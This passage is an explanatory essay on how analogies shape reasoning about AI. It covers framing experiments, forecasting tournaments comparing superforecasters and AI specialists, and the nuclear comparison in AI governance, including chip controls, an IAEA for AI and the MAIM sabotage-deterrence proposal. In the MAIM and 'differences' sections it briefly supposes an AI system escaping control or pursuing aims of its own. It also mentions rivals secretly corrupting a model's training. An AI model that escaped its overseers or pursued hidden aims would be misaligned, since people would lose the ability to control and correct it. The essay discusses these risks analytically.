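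Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the answers after someone else had failed to find the effect, which made it easier to find one. But they had independent evidence for the new classification, and they also ran an experiment that did not need it. They asked 521 people to choose between only two policies, more police patrols and better education, and again found that the metaphor made a difference. They also objected that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast", because the words differ in vividness as well as in whether they are metaphorical.

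Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, put the original open question to 115 people. Those who read about a beast suggested enforcement more often. The p-value was 0.034 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. This analysis also excluded the 26 percent of people who suggested both kinds of measure equally. When they were included, as in the original study, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Christmann and Göhring somewhat overstate these results in calling the study a successful replication.

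A well-placed metaphor probably shifts some people's preferences a little, under conditions that nobody has established. The 18-point difference in the first experiment looks like the high end of what to expect. Neither metaphor contains any information about Addison, so if the city had needed more police, the people who read about a beast would have been right by luck.

### AI as a bomb or an arms race

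As of late 2026, few survey experiments have tested how comparing AI to nuclear weapons or an arms race affects people's views, though many polls ask whether people are worried about AI. In these experiments, one random group reads a description of AI that uses the comparison, and another reads a plain description. They have not settled whether the comparison makes people see more risk or support stricter policies. Claims that talk of a "Manhattan Project for AI" frightens the public, or makes it more warlike, are mostly extrapolated from studies of other subjects.

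The dispute about crime shows what a good experiment would need. It should include a plain description of AI, since just reading about AI may change people's views. The researchers should decide in advance which policies count as strict. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 74 and 56 percent, they would need about 106 people in each group. If the true difference were between 55 and 50 percent, they would need nearly 1,600 in each.

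A further difficulty is that when a scientist compares AI to the bomb, listeners also learn that a scientist thinks AI is very dangerous, and they may reasonably worry more for that reason. To separate this effect from that of the analogy itself, a third group could hear the scientist call AI very dangerous without mentioning the bomb. Even then, the experiment would measure how persuasive the comparison is, not whether it is accurate.

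### Overrating one's own understanding

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand everyday devices. They asked people, at first mainly students at Yale, to rate their understanding of things like zips, flush toilets, locks and sewing machines on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of these devices work and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called people's initial overestimate of their understanding the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The fall was much smaller or absent when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits.

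People in these experiments were not wrong about what a toilet or a lock does, and inference from capability starts with that knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil thought the illusion arose partly because people know what a device and its main parts do, and mistake this for knowing how it works. If so, laypeople have the knowledge they need to reason about AI from what it can do, even if they overestimate how well they understand how it works.

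The illusion can still cause trouble, because people may rely on a theory of how a technology works without noticing. Someone who says that a chatbot can't plan because it only predicts the next word is reasoning from such a theory rather than from what the system can do. So is someone who is sure that AI must want power because it resembles a brain. Both are probably poor judges of the theories they rely on, just as most people who own a flush toilet are poor judges of how siphons work. A layperson who wants to reason only from capability has to check the argument for assumptions about how the system works.

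The other danger concerns the premises about people and governments. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported a similar illusion of understanding about public policies, such as sanctions on Iran or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. People rated their understanding of a policy lower after they tried to explain, step by step, how it would produce its effects. Forecasts of what AI will do to the world depend on this kind of knowledge. Heinlein, who expected the bomb to abolish infantry, might have changed his mind if he had tried to write out, war by war, why a government would choose to use it.

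### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested a procedure for making better use of analogies. They published it in 2007 under the name *structured analogies*. The person who runs it, the administrator, should not be one of the people supplying the analogies. It goes like this:

1. The administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and a list of possible outcomes.
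2. The administrator finds several people who know about similar situations, and has them work separately.
3. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible and notes how they resemble the present one and how they differ.
4. The expert rates each case for similarity, say from 0 to 10, and notes which outcome on the list corresponds to what happened in it.
5. The administrator, not the expert, turns this into a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

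The last step matters most, because experts who make the forecast themselves can list five cases and then ignore them in favour of what they already thought.

Suppose the question is whether the two leading powers will sign a proposed treaty restricting advanced AI. One expert might produce this list, in which the history is real and the ratings are invented:

| Past case | Similarity | Outcome |
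|---|---|---|
| Proposal for international control of atomic energy, 1946 | 6 | The talks failed |
| Treaty banning most nuclear tests, 1963 | 4 | Both superpowers signed |
| Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 1987 | 3 | Both superpowers signed |

The case with the highest rating points to failure, but adding up the ratings for each outcome favors signing by 7 points to 6. The administrator therefore has to choose the rule before seeing the lists. The prediction can also depend heavily on the search for cases. An expert who stopped after 1946 would have had no reason to expect anything but failure.

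Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, which they disguised so that the experts would not recognise them. In one, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from the government. Others involved a hostile takeover, nurses' pay and two countries quarrelling over a river. Experts who relied on their unaided judgement picked the right outcome 32 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. The figure rose to 60 percent for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Discussing the conflicts with other people did not help.

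This is the best experimental evidence that analogies can improve forecasts, but it is fairly modest. More than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong, and the experiment covered only eight conflicts. The 60 percent accuracy may reflect the experts' knowledge as much as the method, since people with two good analogies and direct experience of one of them probably know more about such disputes anyway. Most importantly, disputes over pay and takeovers are common, so the experts had plenty of close cases to choose from. Someone forecasting the effects of advanced AI has far fewer close cases, and hardly anyone now alive has direct experience of the Manhattan Project.

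## Forecasting tournaments: do specialists foresee consequences better?

If people can work out a technology's effects from what it can do, then knowing how it works should give specialists little advantage in predicting those effects. A forecasting tournament can test this, because the organisers ask specialists and other people the same questions and score everyone by the same rule once the outcomes are known. Admiral Leahy's mistake about the bomb doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody put the same question to a comparable group of outsiders.

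The usual rule is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

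In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. A group of skilled generalists gave 2.3 percent. AI systems did it in July 2025, so the scores are:

Specialists: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Generalists: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Anyone who had said 50 percent would have beaten both groups easily. If AI had failed, the generalists would have scored slightly better than the specialists, 0.0005 against 0.007. A single question is therefore weak evidence, and organisers average the scores over many. For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of October 2025, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) scored 0.081 on one continuing test and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model scored 0.101.

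### Tetlock's political experts

From the 1980s until 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. His results, published in 2005, showed that the experts on average did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. They were no more accurate about their own specialities than about subjects they knew mainly from reading the news. Experts who combined many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

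Tetlock and his colleagues later looked for better forecasters in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of that tournament (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

These results only partly support reasoning about AI from its capabilities. They show that people can forecast well without being specialists. But Tetlock's experts specialised in how governments and economies behave, and such reasoning relies on that knowledge instead of physics or computer science. Tetlock's findings therefore cast doubt on forecasts of how rival governments will respond to superintelligence, though not on Brodie's arithmetic about 500 bombers, which required hardly any knowledge of politics.

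### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their arguments. The institute offered them money for persuading others.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. The AI figures come from a summary by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the nuclear figures from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

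| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters about both technologies. The 13 nuclear specialists put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe at 8 percent, and so did the 45 experts on other subjects. This suggests that the experts' greater pessimism didn't come from knowledge of nuclear weapons.

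The result may reflect the kind of expert who took part. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 42 percent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Another reader notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One superforecaster, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning in his part of the tournament. So the tournament compared superforecasters with people who study the dangers of AI but may not know how to build it.

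The nuclear groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but by a factor of more than seven for extinction. The institute suspects that they disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about whether a nuclear war would happen. Some participants thought even a small war could cause nuclear winter, and others doubted that a global war would. As with the damage to the ozone layer, nobody could infer nuclear winter from what the technology is for. Whether it would happen depends on soot, the upper atmosphere and even the season.

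### Four months without agreement

The discussions changed very few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when a question is so distant that no result will embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

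The format probably didn't help. Participants argued through written comments, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his train of thought. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views the most. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

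Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best also gave lower risks. Among AI specialists, the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent rather than 12. But the top fifth was only five people, and predicting other participants' answers is a different task from predicting AI. Superforecasters did better than experts at predicting those answers mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small group and often discuss forecasts with one another.

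The small percentages also look more exact than they are. In a separate survey, members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected the tournament's participants to be less affected by the format, but nobody had tested them.

### What had happened by 2025

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The questions about AI included three on standard tests and one on the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

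| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progressed faster than either group expected, but the specialists came closer on all four. Perhaps they understood the technology better. They may also just tend to expect a lot from their own field, and the questions about climate technology give some support to this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists were more optimistic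 than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

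Members of the public did much worse. The institute's sample of educated people scored as far below the typical participant as someone at the 3rd percentile is below the median. So the results support trusting skilled forecasters who aren't specialists, but not laypeople in general. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear connection with how worried they were about extinction.

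### A standing panel of AI experts

In June 2025 the institute began asking a new panel for monthly forecasts. By November the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. This time it had plenty of technical knowledge. *Introducing LEAP* counts 76 computer scientists, 41 of them professors, and 20 people working at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

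The computer scientists hardly disagreed with the economists, as they should have if knowing how AI works made a large difference to people's predictions. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is quite direct evidence that technical training doesn't change forecasts much. But the groups may agree because they read the same news and the same experts, as Eberhart suspected of the American public in 1946, and they could all be wrong.

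On two questions about AI's abilities, AI reached or nearly reached the median expert's forecast well ahead of time:

| Question | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

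The programming result is less impressive than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, of which the successful model solved five, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out. The forecast about task length (how long the task takes a skilled person) may turn out to be good, but AI nearly reached the December figure in May, while the survey was still open.

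Superforecasters have since moved closer to the specialists' view of AI's impact. In 2025 both groups rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts averaged 7.86 and the superforecasters 7.50. Nine months later the averages were 8.06 and 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). By then the superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. In late 2026 the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the superforecasters' date looks more accurate.

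### Arrival and consequence

Nearly all these results concern *arrival questions*, which ask when a technology will be able to do something. Inference from capability is meant for *consequence questions*, which ask what a capability will do to the world once it exists. A specialist could be better at arrival questions without being better at consequence questions, much as Frisch and Peierls showed that a bomb was possible without claiming any competence in strategy.

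In the arguments they wrote down in 2022 about when advanced AI would arrive, participants mostly discussed a technical question, whether models would keep improving as developers made them larger. Their arguments about whether AI could kill everyone were mostly about how anything could reach the millions of people who live in remote places, and whether governments would give AI control of critical systems because it was efficient or refuse because it was risky. Machine-learning engineers have no special knowledge of those two questions. Participants also discussed whether AI's aims would match people's, and knowing how developers train AI clearly helps to answer that.

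One of the 2022 questions about consequences has been resolved, but the outcome doesn't show which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 1.5 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and the four nuclear specialists who answered gave 2 percent. It didn't happen, so their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.0004. Forecasts of rare disasters always have this problem. If the world reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, that will favour the superforecasters' forecast of a 2.13 percent chance of one over the specialists' 12 percent by only about 11 to 10.

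A survey after the tournament came closer to isolating consequences, because it asked people to suppose that AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The medians for human extinction were:

| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

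The specialists' figure was about nine times the superforecasters', and still six times when both groups supposed that AGI had arrived, which suggests that they disagreed about more than when it would arrive. Timing may still explain some of the remaining gap. A specialist who imagines AGI in 2035 leaves 65 years for something to go wrong before 2100, while a superforecaster who imagines it in 2065 leaves 35. When the question ran to 2200, the specialists' figure was only a little over twice the superforecasters'. The groups were small, with at most 23 specialists, and nobody can say yet which was nearer the truth.

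The panel has also asked about less drastic consequences. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent, and expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2 percent over the same period, when the earlier trend pointed to 6.8 percent. The institute will be able to score these forecasts, but they mix the two kinds of question:

P(effect) = P(capability arrives) × P(effect, if it arrives)

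Suppose two people agree that large job losses can't happen unless AI can do most office work, and that there is a 50 percent chance of them if it can. One thinks there is a 20 percent chance of such AI by 2030 and the other a 60 percent chance, so they forecast large job losses at 10 and 30 percent. If the losses happen, the second person will get the better score, though the two agreed about the consequences of such AI.

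A fairer test would specify the AI's capability in the question. The institute already asks what share of new staff at large technology companies will have a year's experience or less. It could instead ask what that share will be two years after AI first completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. Computer scientists and superforecasters would then start from the same capability, so the difference between their scores would show how much it helps to know how the AI works.

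## The nuclear comparison in AI policy, and where it misleads

Governments can use forecasting tournaments to find out who predicts well, but not to decide what to do about AI. To work that out, many researchers and officials look at how governments handled nuclear technology and ask what to copy.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works of this kind. She searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out works that didn't examine a nuclear case in enough depth or made no recommendations.

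Some of the works study the years around 1945 to see how a society first copes with a powerful new technology. Others cover rivalry between states, and others cover international agencies and treaties. The newest group covers safety rules within one country. For example, nuclear law often makes the operator of a power station liable for accidents, caps that liability and requires the operator to carry insurance, and AI law could do something similar.

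Critics often say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. Hatz replies that much of the research comparing them doesn't need them to be very similar. The nuclear case provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals may see some AI proposals the same way. The nuclear case also makes bold ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work.

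Hatz is right that the nuclear case doesn't have to resemble AI as closely when it serves as a warning or a source of ideas as when someone wants to copy a nuclear policy. But she chose works by researchers who already thought the nuclear case worth studying in detail, so it isn't surprising that they found it useful. Her review shows how researchers use the comparison, but it doesn't show whether their advice would work.

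People also compare AI to many things besides the bomb. In LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists 55 comparisons, including a brain, an alien, a slave, a pollutant and the new electricity. Nuclear weapons appear as an example of a "critical strategic asset". The choice of comparison can matter in court. People suing the makers of image generators have called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Others say the systems are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement, a comparison that would make it much harder to argue that training breaches copyright.

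Maas thinks an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is too generous when someone uses an analogy to support a claim that is either true or false, such as that an image generator stores copies of the pictures it was trained on, or that inspectors can count AI models the way they count fuel rods.

### Chips as uranium

The nuclear policy that people most often try to adapt to AI is control of materials. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few countries can make, and a country with only half the amount needed can't build one. A government can therefore stop a rival from building a bomb by keeping the material from it.

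Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Most come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that this concentration gives governments a way to control chips that they don't have for data or algorithms. They also see limits to the comparison with uranium, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and because anyone who obtains a trained model doesn't need the chips that trained it.

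AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and says that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 310 in five years. Weapon designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but they have not come close to a 32-fold reduction in five years.

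Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, argued about this with Patel on Patel's podcast in April 2026. Patel suggested that computing power is like enriched uranium, which has good uses but nobody wants to export freely. Huang called this "a lousy analogy". He said China already makes plenty of chips and has abundant energy, so it can make up for their lower quality by using more of them. He also said most advances in AI come from better algorithms.

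Patel replied that, by some estimates, China can produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Even if a Chinese company trained a dangerous model, he said, a million copies of an AI hacker would be much worse than a thousand. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic, its developer, had held back the release so that companies could repair their software first.

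Huang's argument is a reason to doubt that export controls can deny China advanced AI altogether, but Patel wasn't relying on their doing so. He said there was no key threshold and that any extra computing power helps. On this view, chip controls delay China's progress, and their value depends on how long the delay is and what people do with the time. A uranium embargo that delayed a country's first bomb by six months would be close to a failure, but a six-month delay in AI might give people very useful time to repair software.

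### An inspectorate for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not secretly diverting material to bombs. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have cited the agency as an example for AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an equivalent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to begin negotiating immediately, so that a first version could exist by 2028.

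IAEA inspectors can do their job partly because nobody can copy plutonium. They can draw up accounts for a plant:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and sends out 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is roughly what the agency thinks a country needs for a first bomb. (In large plants, measurement errors make this harder.)

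The same sum can't reveal the theft of an AI model, because the company still has the model after a thief copies it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes logs of who has had access to a model as the counterpart of nuclear material accounts. Logs would help, but they depend on the company recording every access honestly, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the form of the IAEA without the means of verification that makes the IAEA work.

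Inspectors could count chips instead. In a 2023 study that Hatz discusses, Mauricio Baker thinks this could make AI treaties about as easy to verify as some successful nuclear ones, if governments develop the methods in time. But a chip count shows only how much computing a site can do, not what the site uses it for.

The agency has had trouble even with uranium. It works with the consent of the countries it inspects, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, and cannot enforce anything by itself. Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991 partly through intelligence agencies and informants. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Permanent members of the Security Council can also use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies.

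The treaty also rests on a bargain in which countries that do without the bomb receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament. This bargain depends on a dividing line between civilian and military work, and Klyman and Piliero could not find such a line in AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise argues that civilian and military users of AI need the same models, training methods and hardware.

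That makes the bargain harder to copy, but not impossible. A country could let others use its models over the internet and cut them off if they broke the agreement. That would be easier than taking back a reactor, although a country that has supplied one can stop sending fuel.

The IAEA began work in 1957, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, say the treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. If so, founding an AI agency would not produce an AI agreement between the United States and China, though it might give them somewhere to negotiate one.

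In late 2026 people were still proposing the IAEA as a model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also praises the agency's safety work, which includes agreements to report nuclear accidents and help affected countries. These agreements are probably easier to copy than inspections, because reporting that an AI model has done serious harm doesn't require an inventory of models.

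### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted nuclear deterrence to AI. They argue that a country with superintelligence could dominate all the others, so rivals would have good reason to sabotage any country's attempt to build it, perhaps by secretly corrupting a model's training or, at the extreme, by attacking data centres. They argue that if every country expects this, none will try to race ahead, and they call the arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

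Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective and check whether AI meets them:

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows what would trigger a response | A nuclear attack | No obvious point at which progress becomes intolerable |
| The victim can see it coming | Sensors detect missiles | Developers might hide their work or spread it over many sites |
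| The victim knows who did it | Usually clear | An AI attack could imitate another country's methods |
| The means of retaliation survive | Very likely | Unknown |
| Retaliation works | Very likely | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild |
| The weapons stay under control | Bombs can't launch themselves | An AI system might escape control |
| Both sides understand all this | Yes | Not yet |

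The list is useful, but it compares AI with the wrong part of nuclear history. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to punish an attack, while MAIM is a threat to stop a country from finishing an AI project. A closer precedent is how governments responded when a rival was building its first bomb, and they usually let it happen. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, and Zvi notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

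There are exceptions. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering sabotage would have to take that seriously.

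For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the project, believe it is dangerous, dare to attack it and succeed. If each step has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 41 percent. Even a successful attack might not help for long. Zvi doubts that sabotage would gain more than a few months, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that improvements in hardware and algorithms will make any such arrangement temporary.

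A 41 percent chance of being stopped would deter an AI developer much less than the same chance of nuclear retaliation would deter a country, because the developer can build another data centre if it loses one. Brodie thought that a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, but he was weighing the loss of a country's cities.

Defenders of MAIM have answered some of these points. One replied to Wildeford and Delaney that thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help would be a clear enough danger sign, and that this stage would probably last for months and be visible to rivals. Governments could also negotiate other limits. The nuclear comparison supports this answer, because nuclear red lines also took years of diplomacy. But by October 2026 Google DeepMind had automated only some parts of its AI research, so a rival may find it hard to tell when human help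 has ended.

Another dispute is over who would be the aggressor. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance, and that the threat is self-defence. This reply has some merit if the project would lead to dominance, but a government that is wrong about that would be bombing a company whose work posed no such threat.

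### What the differences block

The comparison fails for different reasons depending on the policy, so it helps to match each difference between AI and nuclear weapons with the conclusion it undermines.

| Difference | Conclusion it blocks | How it makes AI look |
|---|---|---|
| AI has uses across the whole economy | Countries can give it up at little cost | Safer in most uses, but harder to restrict |
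| Anyone with a copy of a model can copy it again | Governments can limit who has it after its release | More dangerous |
| Private companies build most of it | An agreement between governments binds the people doing the work | Either |
| Its strategic value rises gradually | Getting it first changes everything at once | Safer |
| Inspectors can't easily see what it can do | A treaty will catch cheats | More dangerous |
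| It has had no Hiroshima | Governments already agree on the danger | Safer so far |
| It may act for itself | Whoever owns it controls it | More dangerous |

Three of the seven differences make AI look more dangerous than the bomb. Unlike a bomb, for example, an AI system could act without anyone choosing to use it, and it can be sent over the internet. Yet people who reject the nuclear comparison often conclude that AI is less dangerous than the comparison suggests. AI Frontiers says that AI is not a weapon, and proposes governing it through bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization instead.

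Counting the differences doesn't help either. Klyman and Piliero chart ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences. They reasonably conclude that the differences are more important, but how important each one is depends on the policy. For instance, the fact that companies make money from AI matters a great deal for a ban on AI but hardly at all for a rule about reporting accidents.

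The main effect of AI's wide usefulness is to make its development harder to stop. When Sweden gave up the idea of a nuclear bomb, it lost little that ordinary Swedes would have noticed. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose medicines, software and a good deal of income. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that either economic or military competition alone would keep AI development going.

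Private ownership makes AI less like the Manhattan Project, in which the government owned the plants and the bombs, and more like nuclear power, where companies run reactors that regulators license and can shut down. A government may find it easier to regulate a company than to negotiate with a nuclear-armed rival. But AI companies have a commercial reason to get their models to as many customers as possible, which makers of atomic bombs never had.

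So far, AI's strategic value has grown gradually, unlike that of nuclear weapons. Even one crude nuclear weapon makes other countries much more careful about attacking its owner, whereas an old AI model gives its owner no comparable protection. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead. People who expect such a lead have more reason to use the nuclear comparison than people who expect AI to improve steadily. The two groups need to settle that disagreement before they can agree on the comparison.

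Gradualness is reassuring about sudden domination, but it is also why MAIM has no obvious red line.

Governments were less united after Hiroshima than they appear in several works in Hatz's review, which contrast that response with the less unified one to AI so far. Everyone knew what the bomb had done, but the Baruch Plan still failed, and even the treaty banning most nuclear tests took until 1963. A disaster would make people take AI more seriously, but the nuclear record gives little reason to expect rivals to agree about it quickly.

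The difference in the last row of the table weakens the comparison most, because nearly every nuclear lesson assumes that the danger comes from what governments decide to do with their weapons. If an AI system pursued an aim of its own, deterring governments wouldn't deter the system, though capability alone doesn't establish that a system has such an aim. An AI system might also refuse an order to kill civilians, which a bomb can't do, so the same independence could occasionally make AI safer.

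Some nuclear lessons are still useful when verification is weak. Klyman and Piliero recommend agreements about behaviour, such as the one that kept American and Soviet warships from operating dangerously close together, because they restrict what countries do rather than what they own. They also mention that the United States shared with the Soviet Union its technology for *permissive action links*, locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an equivalent for AI. But Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding which suggests that sharing more complicated safety technology requires a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing its secrets. Sharing an AI safety method may require the same trust if the method exposes how a company trains its models.

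### Pictures and arguments

The name MAIM also draws on the Cold War. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* remarks on how effective such evocative acronyms are. The name can lead readers to assume that MAIM must work rather like MAD, even if they haven't checked the seven conditions.

In 2024 this kind of effect led to a broader dispute among people who discuss the risks of AI. Critics said that people in these discussions chose analogies for the picture they evoke and then treated them as arguments. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and maul its owner as an adult. Critics asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. A chimpanzee shows that a well-treated creature *could* turn dangerous, but showing that AI probably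 will would require a base rate from all the relevant cases, including golden retrievers.

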